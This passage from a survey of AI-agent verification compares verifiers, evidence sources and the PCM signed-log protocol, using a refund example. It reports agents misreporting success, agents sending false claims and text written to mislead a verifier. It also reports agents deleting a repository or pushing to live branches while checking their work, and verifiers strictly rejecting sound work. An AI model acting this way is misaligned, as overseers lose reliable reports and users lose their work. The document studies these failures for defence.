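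Claims that something did not happen need extra care, because a search with no matches may only mean that the investigator used the wrong words. Before Sauron accepts that the agent never called a particular tool, software checks every recorded tool call. Even then, the agent might have done the same thing with a different tool.

A verified claim can still be the wrong evidence for a requirement. The claim "The refund tool returned success" has a valid type and locator, and the trace supports it, but it does not settle R1. Sauron guards against this with an instruction that makes the final state "the source of truth" and a finalizer that checks whether the claims support the verdict. Sauron worked well in the main test, with an F1 of 0.96 compared with 0.92 for Gandalf without the trace. But unlike Agent-as-a-Verifier, it does not mark R1 in advance as a requirement that must be checked against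 the final state.

### ADF-EA: a contract names the source

*ADF-EA* does make that kind of assignment in advance, for agents that operate devices such as heaters and robot arms. Each device capability has a contract that states when an agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence establishes the effect, and what may happen after an interruption. A runtime, software between the agent and the devices, connects each contract to a particular tool for acting and a particular source for observing.

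The contract for heating shows how specific this can be. In the tested case, the temperature had to be between 79 and 81°C. The runtime required three consecutive readings, one second apart and none more than 20 seconds old, from a sensor provider separate from the heater. The heater's own acknowledgement does not count as evidence of the effect. The agent cannot send the check to the heater instead, however convincing its reply. (All the devices in these tests were simulated.)

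Three final sensor readings of 80°C can verify that the vessel is hot, but not that the command heated it, because it may already have been hot. *ADF-EA* similarly notes that seeing a door open does not prove that a particular command opened it. If the requirement is that the command heated the vessel, a contract that relied on the final readings would send the check to the wrong source.

When readings are missing or too old, the runtime may allow further observation, but it does not let the agent simply repeat the action. In the refund example, suppose the refund call times out and nothing the agent can read shows whether the money went out. Retrying may pay the customer twice, and stopping may leave the customer with nothing. *ADF-EA* proves that if the payment system neither blocks nor reverses duplicates, no controller with only this information can guarantee that it will never falsely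 report success, never pay twice and always finish the job. The proof uses two situations that look alike, as Huang's does for verifiers.

In three simulated household runs, an agent had to put an object in a container and close it. The object went in, but the experiment withheld all evidence of this. Across the three runs, the agents tried four times to place the object again. The runtime blocked every attempt, which avoided repeating an action that might already have worked, but the agents stopped with the containers still open and the task unfinished.

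A controlled comparison ran four systems through 17 scenarios with problems such as stale readings or evidence about the wrong object. ADF-EA finished all 14 scenarios that the rules allowed it to finish, with proper evidence, and sent no forbidden commands. A system that forwarded the agent's commands finished 11 with proper evidence and sent 14 forbidden commands.

A contract can also block sound work. In another test, the contracts stayed fixed while the systems tried six new combinations of actions. ADF-EA failed to start one of them because its software required some action to produce a fact that was already true. The three comparison systems completed all six.

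### What a separate checker adds

An agent may fail to check its work even when it has access to the evidence. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Veritas group) tested 17 ways of building checks into coding agents. After editing files, the agents ran a recognisable check before their next edit only 6 to 14% of the time.

The simplest remedy tested was an instruction in the working agent's prompt to run the deliverable through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects. For a game or a web page, this meant displaying it and trying the main controls. Other designs reminded the agent to check its work as it went, or made it check again when it tried to finish.

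The last group of designs used a separate critic. The critic started with a fresh context, ran its own checks in the same environment and sent the problems it found back to the working agent to fix. It always saw the task and the agent's changes, and in some versions it also saw the trace.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −3.2 |
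| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.2 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

The first two columns give the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven models on about 30 tasks per benchmark. The last column comes from 18 visual tasks in which people compared the result with work done without the added check. It shows the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

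The critic helped by trying different tests from the working agent's, although both used the same environment and so had access to the same evidence. In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern for log files. It tested the pattern and declared the work finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed the benchmark's tests. However, the critic always ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven working models, so some of the gain may come from using a second model rather than from the critic's independence.

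Giving the critic the trace as well as the changes helped on Terminal-Bench, but on the visual tasks critics did better without the trace. A designer should therefore give the critic the trace only when a requirement depends on it, as R2 does.

### The refund requirements in a fixed and an adaptive design

Suppose the shop tries two designs. In the fixed design, a planner model assigns each refund requirement to a verifier before the work begins. In the adaptive design, one investigator has access to the trace, the database and the spreadsheet, and chooses its probes after the work is finished. Either design can settle R1 to R5, but each could go wrong in the ways the table shows.

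| Requirement | Possible mistake in the fixed design | Possible mistake in the adaptive design |
|---|---|---|
| R1: refund is in the database | The planner tests the status field that the agent returns | The investigator stops after finding "success" in the trace |
| R2: customer confirmed first | The planner assigns the database probe, which reads a field the agent filled in | The investigator finds a confirmation but never compares its time with the refund's |
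| R3: refund equals the looked-up amount | The planner writes $120 into the check, so nothing reads the lookup | The investigator takes the figure from the refund call instead of the lookup |
| R4: spreadsheet recalculates without errors | The planner assigns a text reader, which sees only stored values | The investigator scans the stored values for errors and never recalculates |
| R5: reply states the amount | The planner assigns the database probe, which finds the amount but not the reply | The investigator finds the amount in the database and never reads the reply |
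| R6: customer's bank received the money | The planner treats the shop's record of sending the money as proof of arrival | The investigator makes the same substitution, or keeps searching until its budget runs out |

The mistake for R4 is easy to make with common tools. Sauron's instructions suggest checking formulas with openpyxl, a Python library. It can read a formula or the value a spreadsheet program last saved, but it cannot recalculate the formula. To settle R4, the investigator would have to run a program that recalculates formulas.

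A mistake in a fixed route affects every run that uses the same plan, but it is easier to find because an engineer can read the plan before a run starts. An adaptive verifier may check R1 properly in one run and look no further than the tool's reply in the next. The engineer can find that mistake only by reading the receipts, or by planting faults and counting how often the verifier misses them.

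An adaptive design handles unexpected cases better. If a customer confirms by telephone, a fixed check of the trace will wrongly fail R2. An investigator might notice a mention of the call and look for its record, if the pipeline gives it access to call records. But an investigator also reads text that the working agent wrote, which can steer its search. For example, a closing message could point it to the "customer confirmed" field. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway a verifier can still mislead Sauron's model-based checks.

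The shop could combine the two designs. A contract would specify the source for each requirement, such as the refund table for R1, and an investigator would find the relevant record within that source. The investigator could still open other sources for leads, but the pipeline would accept only records from the specified source as proof.

### Who decides that a verifier is qualified?

VeriMAP leaves this decision to the planner, which makes it before any result exists. Xu and colleagues warn that weaker planners may write worse verification functions. Gandalf's judge makes the decision itself when it concludes that it has seen enough evidence. Sauron splits the decision between the investigator, which picks the evidence, and the finalizer, which decides whether it is sufficient.

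In ADF-EA, people write the contracts, and the runtime relies on them being correct. Software can check that every effect has an evidence requirement and that no two capabilities share an identity, but it can't check whether the sensor named in a contract measures the right vessel.

A verifier has difficulty identifying what it can't observe, because nothing it sees reveals those gaps. It needs another source, such as documentation, an engineer's note or a database query, to determine what the refund tool's "success" actually means. A planner model has the same problem and may have even less information about how the shop's software behaves.

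An engineer can work out which evidence would show that a requirement was met, but cannot do this for thousands of requirements one at a time. It is more practical for people to judge what each evidence source can prove and for a model to match requirements to sources. For example, a shop may have thousands of refund tasks but only one refund tool and one refund table. A single note that the tool's reply does not prove the refund was saved applies to all those tasks.

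The shop can then test the model's assignments. It could cancel a test refund in the database while leaving the trace unchanged, and see whether the verifier assigned to R1 detects the cancellation.

### What each role may read and change

A verifier needs access to every source its requirements depend on, and it often needs somewhere to run code. It should not be able to change the work it is checking, or its verdict may apply to work the agent never produced. For example, a verifier that finds a broken formula might repair it, then truthfully report that the spreadsheet recalculates without errors.

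A check can also damage good work. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that required an agent to set up a code repository that published web pages automatically. One agent, following an instruction to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the publishing script, and the agent failed the task despite trying to rebuild it. Another agent pushed test pages to the live branches and left them there. Without the added verification instructions, the same two models passed. Both agents were checking their own work, but a separate verifier with the same permissions could do the same damage.

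Ordinary checks often write data, so telling a verifier not to change anything is not enough. Recalculating a spreadsheet may save new values, and a test suite may leave records in a database. Gandalf and Sauron therefore run code on copies of the files and cannot alter the originals.

The verifier's permissions on outside services need limits too, because testing the refund tool may pay out real money even from a copied workspace. In the banking tests, Gandalf had 15 read-only tools that worked on a fixed snapshot of the data. In the personal-productivity tests, Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's access to any action that would change an application. For R1, the database probe needs permission only to read the refund table.

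When an investigator in Sauron cites a query to a live service, the claim check repeats the query. If the record has changed between the two queries, the check may reject a claim that was true when the investigator made it. Gandalf reduces this risk by waiting until the working agent has finished, although other programs may still change a live service.

The following permissions would suit the refund pipeline:

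| Role | What it needs | What the pipeline should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read the task, the company policy and the list of evidence sources | Weakening a requirement after the work has failed it |
| Working agent | Issue the refund, edit the spreadsheet and write to the customer | Editing the trace, the checks or the verdicts |
| Investigator | Read the trace and the refund table, and run code on a copy of the spreadsheet | Changing the original files or any live record |
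| Claim checker | Read one claim and the evidence it cites | Seeing the investigator's reasoning |
| Software that records verdicts | Store each verdict with its evidence | Accepting a verdict from the working agent |

The planner's restriction matters in a design like VeriMAP, where the planner responds to repeated failures by reading what went wrong and writing a new plan with new verification functions. Replanning is useful if the first function was too strict, and it raised VeriMAP's score on BigCodeBench-Hard from 31.1% to 40.5%. But a planner could also get past a failed check by writing an easier one. If R1 fails because the refund is missing, a new plan may try the refund again or use a different tool, but its check should still require the refund to be in the database.

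## How much does access to the right evidence improve verdicts?

Access to the right evidence can improve a verifier's verdicts greatly or hardly at all, depending on how many requirements must be checked against that evidence. The most informative tests vary only what a single verifier can read. Most published comparisons are between whole systems that also differ in their prompts, tools and procedures.

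### Five verifiers on the same assistant runs

Sanayei and colleagues used 100 runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant on requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. The median run had 20 tool calls. Two people with access to the trace, the final state and the files judged each of the 2,586 requirements. They agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest.

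A model then sorted the requirements by the evidence they need. It labelled 2,175 as outcome requirements, which a verifier can check from the final reply, the stored data or the files. The other 411 are process requirements, such as the agent using a certain tool or doing things in the right order. A manual review of 200 labels agreed with 99% of them.

All five verifiers below ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the final reply. The scores are F1 on unmet requirements.

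| Verifier | Final state | Trace | F1, all | F1, process | F1, outcome | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | ✓ | ✓ | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 65 |
| Gandalf | ✓ | | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 121 |
| Archipelago | ✓ | | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 124 |
| Autorubric | | | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 688 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | ✓ | ✓ | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1,204 |

Comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because F1 also depends on the share of unmet requirements, which may differ between the two groups.

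Autorubric, which read only the request and the reply, made more than five times as many mistakes as Gandalf or Archipelago, which could also inspect the final state. Adding the trace seems to matter less here. Sauron, which had the trace, made 56 fewer mistakes than Gandalf, while the two annotators first disagreed on roughly 130 requirements. But averaged over eight underlying models, Sauron beat Gandalf by 0.07 on process requirements, where the trace should help, and by only 0.01 on outcome requirements.

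Agent-as-a-Judge shows that access is not enough. It could read both sources, yet its F1 was 0.52, barely above the roughly 0.46 a verifier would get by flagging every requirement. It rejected 1,093 requirements that the agent had met. Its fixed sequence of steps was designed for code projects, which may explain its poor results on a personal assistant's work.

Gandalf reached 0.90 on process requirements without the trace because the final state and the reply contain indirect clues. These clues work as long as the agent's account usually matches what it did. A test on ordinary runs can therefore understate how much the trace would matter with an agent that misreports its work.

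### What happens when the clues stop matching

The suite by Sanayei and colleagues deliberately breaks that link. It has 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault. In some faulty versions, an error replaces a successful tool result. In others, a required call comes after the final reply instead of before it, or the agent sends an outsider a message that nobody requested. The researchers made each edit themselves, so they knew the right verdict without asking annotators. They excluded runs in which a second identical call could still have satisfied the requirement.

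Gandalf and Autorubric were each tested twice, once with the full trace and once without it. The score is again the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so guessing scores about zero.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with the trace | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with the trace | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
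| Gandalf | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.17 |

Without the trace, Gandalf performed little better than chance, although it had scored 0.90 on process requirements in ordinary runs. The trace raised its detection rate by 0.22 and lowered its false-alarm rate by 0.36. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting sound work less often, which a developer would miss by measuring only how many faults Gandalf caught.

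The trace would add less in everyday use than it does in the suite, because many of the suite's planted faults are visible only in the trace. Only 16% of the requirements in the assistant runs concerned process.

Access alone cannot explain Sauron's remaining 0.28 lead over Gandalf, because both could read the trace and the state. Gandalf received the trace as a block of text with its standard instructions, whereas Sauron has tools and instructions made for searching traces. Searching was not always better, though. On calls made in the wrong order, Sauron scored 0.69, while Autorubric, which had the whole trace in its prompt, scored 1.00.

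### One verifier with and without the evidence

Sauron's F1 depended far more on having the trace than on how Sauron read it. In the cleanest comparison in this study, Sanayei and colleagues removed the trace and left Sauron's model, budget and access to the final state unchanged. On 860 verdicts, this lowered F1 by 0.15, from 0.96 to 0.81. Switching off Sauron's checks on its own claims lowered F1 by 0.03, and putting the whole trace in the prompt instead of having Sauron search it raised F1 by 0.01.

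The 0.15 figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, because 354 of the 860 verdicts came from the planted-fault suite. The study also includes no version of Sauron that has the trace but not the final state, so it does not show which source contributes more.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated the effect of evidence from the effect of instructions. The setting was a simulated support desk where a script handled refund requests correctly. Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time, such as issuing a refund without checking that the order was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the runs under four conditions, with these scores on the faults that left the reply unchanged:

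| What the model read | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The instruction to check each step was useless without the steps. Once the model had them, the better instruction added 0.31.

The same study shows that a blind verifier can easily look competent if only the faults it flags are counted. In the first round of runs, the model that read only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the corresponding sound runs just as often. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, those rates fell to between 20% and 26%, although the model and the runs had not changed, and the score was zero both times.

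Real pipelines can hide evidence unintentionally. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested three ways this happens, using about 2,200 recorded runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks. They collapsed several steps into one larger action, showed only the result that a sub-agent returned, or replaced the early history with a marker. Seven models judged each case before and after the change, using four procedures.

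When steps were collapsed, the verifier changed to a wrong verdict or gave none in 31.0% of the cases it had judged correctly with the full record. The share was 30.9% when a sub-agent's work was hidden and 20.3% when the early history was missing. In the refund example, the log reader would no longer qualify to check R2 if a sub-agent handled the conversation and the main trace contained only "refund completed", because it would have no record of when the customer confirmed.

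Part of this loss is instability, because a borderline verdict can flip after any change to the input. In a smaller test with two of the models, Sheshanarayana and Goli tried three ways of recovering lost verdicts:

- Asking again with the same reduced evidence recovered 23 to 33% of them.
- Restoring the names and order of the actions, but not their contents, recovered 34 to 54%.
- Restoring the exact record recovered 74 to 83%.

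Restoring the record yields a recovery rate 43 to 58 percentage points higher than just asking again. This difference measures the value of the missing evidence better than the total recovery rate does.

How a verifier handles missing evidence depends on its procedure. When steps were collapsed, verifiers that simply gave a verdict changed 15.8% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones and left 0.7% undecided. Verifiers that first had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient changed 10.6% to wrong ones and left 24.0% undecided, so they made fewer false statements about the work but lost more correct verdicts overall.

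Access to the final state helps for similar reasons. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, compared judges on the same model with and without tools for inspecting the environment. The benchmark has 516 recorded runs from 155 tasks, and the researchers replayed the database, file and office runs so that the judge could examine the result. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. (These scores mostly concern whole runs, so they are not comparable with F1 on single requirements.)

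The gains varied widely by type of task. GPT-5 mini gained 31.2 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 1.8 on tasks in the database system Postgres. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 24.8 points on PowerPoint and 6.4 on Postgres. This is probably because a record of database work already contains the commands and their results, while a record of clicks and keystrokes shows little about the finished slides. However, there were only 42 PowerPoint runs, and some of the gain may come from the extra work a judge with tools does before reaching its verdict.

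*OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar gap on desktop tasks. A program that read the application's internal state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that read the agent's trace and screenshots matched them on 95. Some of the mistakes are hard to see on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. The verifiers differed in more than access, since one was a program written for the task and the other was a general model.

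### When the trace and the final state disagree

Two of the 13 kinds of planted fault put the trace and the final state in conflict. In a state mismatch, Sanayei and colleagues changed a stored value but left the agent's report of it alone. In a silent write failure, they removed a value that a tool had reported saving. Access to the trace did not help Gandalf or Autorubric here:

| Verifier | Score on state mismatches | Score on silent write failures |
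|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gandalf with the trace | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Autorubric with the trace | −0.94 | −0.20 |

Autorubric has no way to inspect the final state, so a longer trace only gives it more of the same account.

Gandalf could have opened the final state, but the trace was already in its input, and a record of successful calls can look like a complete answer. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write no closing message, and the best AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. The judges treated long, complex series of actions as a sign of success, even when explicitly told to verify that data had been written. In Mohammadi's test, one kind of fault was an invented promise in the reply, which the model could have caught by comparing the reply with the steps. The model scored 0.16 on this fault when it read only the reply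 and 0.18 when it read and checked every step.

A verifier that passed every version would score zero, so overlooked conflicts alone do not explain the negative scores. Autorubric's score of −0.94 on 49 pairs means it correctly judged at most three of the faulty versions and at most three of the sound ones. Sanayei and colleagues count an abstention or a missing verdict as an error on either version. Autorubric may therefore have rejected sound work or often returned no verdict, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

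Archipelago did better because it compares the stored data before and after the run. A write that never happened is missing from the list of changes, and Archipelago never reads the tool's claim that the write succeeded. To detect a state mismatch, it also needs the reported value, which it can find only if the final reply repeats it. This probably explains its lower score on mismatches.

### Banking files and live applications

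Dücker and colleagues compared four verifiers on the 2,464 investment-banking requirements and on 396 requirements from 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar or contacting people. The productivity set is not public. Two practising bankers judged each banking requirement in the original files, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. About a third of the banking requirements were unmet, compared with 60% of the productivity requirements.

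In these tests, Autorubric read the log, and Gandalf had access to both the trace and the files. All four verifiers ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell below gives the percentage of wrong verdicts in banking, then in productivity. A dash means the productivity set had fewer than five such requirements.

| Kind of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | Autorubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 9.2 / 5.3 | 10.3 / 21.8 | 18.5 / 19.8 | 11.1 / 7.6 |
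| Literal data points | 4.8 / 3.0 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 11.8 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 4.3 |
| Calculations | 7.0 / – | 9.0 / – | 19.3 / – | 11.8 / – |
| Accounting logic | 10.9 / – | 13.0 / – | 23.9 / – | 16.2 / – |
| Visual presentation | 16.1 / – | 16.2 / – | 25.0 / – | 17.0 / – |
| Links between components | 15.4 / 10.0 | 14.5 / 36.7 | 28.8 / 30.0 | 14.1 / 20.0 |
| Governance and narrative | 10.3 / 13.6 | 8.0 / 34.8 | 14.5 / 30.3 | 9.3 / 17.2 |

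Archipelago nearly matched Gandalf in banking, where the work was in documents and Archipelago could read their extracted text. It had the lowest error rate on the governance and narrative category, which in banking includes checking that a document contains the right disclaimers. In the productivity set, the same category includes checking whether the agent sent a message, which depends on what happened inside an application. Archipelago's error rate in this category rose from 8.0% in banking to 34.8% in productivity.

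Nearly all of Archipelago's mistakes in the productivity set were rejections of good work. In an average pass through the data, it rejected about 80 of the 160 met requirements and passed six of the 236 unmet ones. Gandalf rejected about six of the met requirements. Autorubric made the opposite mistake more often, passing 23 unmet requirements and rejecting seven met ones. Both patterns fit what the verifiers could read. A snapshot may contain no sign of a message that the agent sent, while a trace can make an action look successful when the result was wrong.

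Autorubric had a low overall error rate in banking even though it could not open spreadsheets, because the trace recorded much of what the agent wrote into the files. That was often enough to check a constant or confirm that a section existed. The gap between Autorubric and Gandalf was wider on calculations and accounting logic, at about five percentage points each.

Dücker and colleagues also attribute Autorubric's 17.0% error rate on visual presentation to its lack of access to the finished work. Gandalf could open the files and still got 16.1% wrong, so the comparison gives little support for this explanation. Links between components were also hard for every verifier. Gandalf did slightly worse on them in banking than Autorubric, so the ability to open several files did not ensure that it traced values between them correctly. The productivity set had only 20 requirements of this kind,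 so the large differences there are uncertain.

### When more access changes nothing

Dücker and colleagues tested two additions to Gandalf separately. One was a set of tools for querying market data and company filings, and the other was written guidance on banking conventions. They tried all four combinations on the banking requirements:

| Query tools | Guidance | F1 on unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|
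| Yes | Yes | 0.877 |
| Yes | No | 0.881 |
| No | Yes | 0.873 |
| No | No | 0.877 |

The scores differ by at most 0.008, and the statistical analysis found no clear effect of either addition on F1. The guidance did increase the share of requirements Gandalf marked unmet by 2.2 percentage points, which caught more real faults but also produced more false alarms.

This does not show that access to the environment is worthless, because Gandalf could open the delivered files and run code in all four versions. The working agent had also saved much of the market data into those files, so the query tools mostly gave Gandalf another way to get evidence it already had. Many requirements also included the expected figure.

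The same thing happened with RewardKit, a similar verifier from another team. It scored 0.885 on the banking requirements with the files alone, and 0.884 when Dücker and colleagues added the trace, the query tools and the full task instruction.

Extra evidence can make verdicts worse. Shi and colleagues gave judges of office tasks a screenshot, a structured text description of what was on the screen, or both. The judges did best with both on Excel tasks, but with screenshots alone on Word tasks. The researchers suggest that redundant input can distract the judge.

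### Access, design and who ran the test

Sauron's lead over Gandalf on the assistant runs reflects both its access to the trace and its different way of working. A third test by Sanayei and colleagues helps separate the two. It uses TRAIL, a set of 148 recorded runs in which people marked 841 errors that agents had actually made. There is no final state to inspect, so every verifier had only the trace. On the larger part of the set, Sauron scored 0.53 at identifying the kinds of error present, and Gandalf scored 0.46. Sauron also found 73% of the marked locations, compared with Gandalf's 53%. Part of Sauron's lead therefore remains when both have the same access.

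The underlying model also affects verdicts. In banking with Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 was 0.892 and Archipelago's was 0.765. Archipelago had the same access to the evidence with both models, but it wrongly rejected about 238 more requirements per pass with GPT-5.4.

The two research groups also got different results when comparing Archipelago with Gandalf on assistant work. The verifiers tied at 0.92 in the test by Sanayei and colleagues, but Gandalf led by 0.955 to 0.842 in the productivity test by Dücker and colleagues. This may be because Sanayei and colleagues packaged the environment's data as files for Archipelago to compare, whereas much of the evidence in the productivity test was inside applications that Gandalf could query. If so, Archipelago's rank depended largely on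 what the researchers included in its snapshot.

Each group built one of the verifiers it tested, Sauron in one case and Gandalf in the other, and reported that its own came first overall. Its choices of instructions and adapters could have unintentionally favoured its own verifier. This is less of a concern when a group compares the same verifier with and without certain evidence, as when Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf the trace and its score on planted faults rose by 0.58. It is also less of a concern when a result doesn't favour the group reporting it, such as Dücker and colleagues' finding that RewardKit matched Gandalf's F1 on the banking work with three of the four models they tried.

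## Why do verifiers with the right evidence still make mistakes?

Sauron could read the trace, final state and files of the assistant runs, but it disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. Agent-as-a-Verifier could run checks on each attempt's final state, but it did not rank a successful attempt first in six of 36 tasks. Both teams traced these errors by hand and found that some came from misread requirements, some from checking the work against itself, and some from checks that could not run. Separate experiments suggest that errors also occur when the evidence changes before it reaches the verifier.

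### The verifier misreads the requirement

Sanayei and colleagues sorted the 65 disagreements as follows:

| What Sauron did | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read a requirement more strictly than the annotators | 34 | Rejected "next billing May 22" because the requirement gave the date as May 22, 2026 |
| Read a description of bad behaviour more broadly than the annotators | 14 | Counted a note in a dated memory file as a forbidden modification |
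| Read a requirement more leniently | 6 | Accepted payments of $1,470 and $570, listed separately, as a stated total of $2,040 |
| Misunderstood a requirement or ignored its condition | 5 | Failed the agent for not rechecking data after a question that the user never asked |
| Agreed that no violation had occurred but used the opposite label | 3 | Returned "unmet" to mean that the bad behaviour was absent |
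| Ran out of budget | 2 | Returned "unmet" by default |
| Missed a violation | 1 | Accepted a milestone labelled "LLC filed" as support for a claim about a filing |

The first two rows make up 48 of the 65 cases, and in all 48 the strict reading counted against the agent. All but the last three cases were about how to read the requirement. More evidence would not have settled the billing date, because Sauron and the annotators had the same text and disagreed about whether the year mattered.

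The strict reading is sometimes right. A missing year in a billing date is a real defect if another program will read the date. The human labels partly reflect a convention about how much to forgive, and the two annotators at first disagreed with each other on about twice as many requirements. Sauron's developers also did the sorting, and an outsider might call some of the strict readings plain mistakes.

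In two of the six tasks that Agent-as-a-Verifier missed, it refuted the only successful attempt because of one clause in the task. Sun and colleagues give the example of a video-processing task with a clause naming three Python libraries that the program could use. The verifier refuted a successful attempt because it also imported `sys`, a module that comes with Python. A stronger model in the same system made the same mistake.

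Some verifiers are strict by design. Under one verifier prompt in Zhang and colleagues' study of agent harnesses, work counts as unfinished if the agent may have misinterpreted an ambiguous requirement. This suits a critic whose objections go back to the agent, since a needless objection only leads to another round of work. If the verdict is a final score, the same rule penalizes good work.

The remedy is to write the intended reading into the requirement. In the refund example, R5 requires the reply to state the amount but leaves open whether "a full refund" is enough. A contract could require a figure in dollars and accept both "$120" and "120 dollars". The "applies when" line in the contracts for R1 and R2 would also have prevented the error about the question nobody asked.

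### The check takes its reference from the work

In another two of the six tasks, the verifier passed a failed attempt because it judged correctness against what the agent had left behind. In one of these tasks, the agent had repaired a database, and the verifier based its content checks on the repaired copy. Any error in the repair would therefore appear in both the delivered data and the reference, and the two would match. The stronger model also accepted this attempt.

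The system's rule that some conditions need evidence from the final state could not prevent this. The repaired database was part of the final state, and the rule does not restrict who wrote the evidence.

Agents that test their own work are especially exposed to this problem. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, replayed its commands up to that point, and ran the official tests on the result. They then compared the outcome with the agent's own checks:

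- The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of runs.
- Their checks exposed 61.4% of the incorrect solutions.
- When the checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.
- When the checks found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

The last figure is so low partly because most first solutions were wrong. The reported averages imply that only about 31% were correct. If 70% had been correct, a clean result from the same checks would have been right roughly 85% of the time. The study doesn't separate circular checks from other weak ones, but an agent that has misunderstood a task can easily write a test for the same wrong task, and its solution will pass.

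Evidence that the checked agent can alter is generally weak. If the agent can produce the same record whether or not it met the requirement, the verifier sees the same thing in both cases and, by Huang's proposition, can't decide between them. This can happen even when the agent is honest, because a mistake can end up in both the work and the record. The exception is a requirement about the record itself. The agent wrote the spreadsheet that R4 concerns and the reply that R5 concerns, but the verifier is judging those items themselves, not using them as evidence of something else.

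Two recent systems build this principle into their rules. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers, labels each piece of evidence "attested" or "asserted". The agent's completion message is asserted, so it can suggest where to look but cannot alone show that a requirement was met. The result of a database query can count as attested, even if the agent wrote the value it returns. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends, where practical, reading evidence from a system other than the one that took the action. After a request to deploy new software, for example, the verifier would query the running server for its software version. The same model that acted can read this evidence, because the independence comes from the source of the evidence rather than from who reads it.

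### A recorder the agent cannot control

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a way to keep the record out of the agent's hands. PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for agents that send each other claims such as "the tests passed". It works in four steps:

1. Each tool call goes first to a signer, a service outside the agent's control that holds all the signing keys. The signer decides whether to allow the call and records the decision in a log that the agent cannot write to.
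2. For calls that matter, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer records the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent sends a claim, it attaches the log records that support it, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records, then marks each claim as failed, unproven or proven. If the only support for a claim is what the agent itself reported, the receiver cannot mark it proven.

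The log is a Merkle tree. The signer computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each record, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs that last hash. Changing any record would change the last hash. Proving that a record belongs to a log of 1,000 records takes at most ten hashes, so the receiver doesn't need the whole log.

A verifier that reads a protected log can still make a mistake if the agent chose some of the words in it. In Ghosh's running example, also a $120 refund on order 81, one agent claims that a person approved the refund. Agents name their own calls, so an agent could label a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and cite that approval for the refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this. The current version requires the approval, the request that the person answered, and the signer's record of the tool call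 behind that request. It can also check that the approval covers the refund in question.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real tool runs, 712 of them false. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, accepted 76 with a warning that something was unproven, and accepted ten outright. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the false messages, and fixed flaws that an earlier run had exposed. The results are therefore better evidence that PCM blocks attacks Ghosh anticipated than that it would block new ones.

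All ten accepted lies used genuine but outdated evidence. In five, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first of two writes to a file. *Loop Engineering* addresses this problem by requiring each evidence record to include the version of the work it describes. The pipeline can close a task only if every required claim has a passing record for the current version.

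PCM also relies on the signer and the executor to be honest. The agent may have configured the test suite, so a genuine pass can come from a suite that tests nothing. The sender also chooses which records to attach, so the receiver can't conclude that an event never happened just because no record of it is attached.

In the refund pipeline, a log of this kind would help with R2 by making the trace harder to fake, but checking R1 would still require a database query.

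### The evidence changes on its way to the verifier

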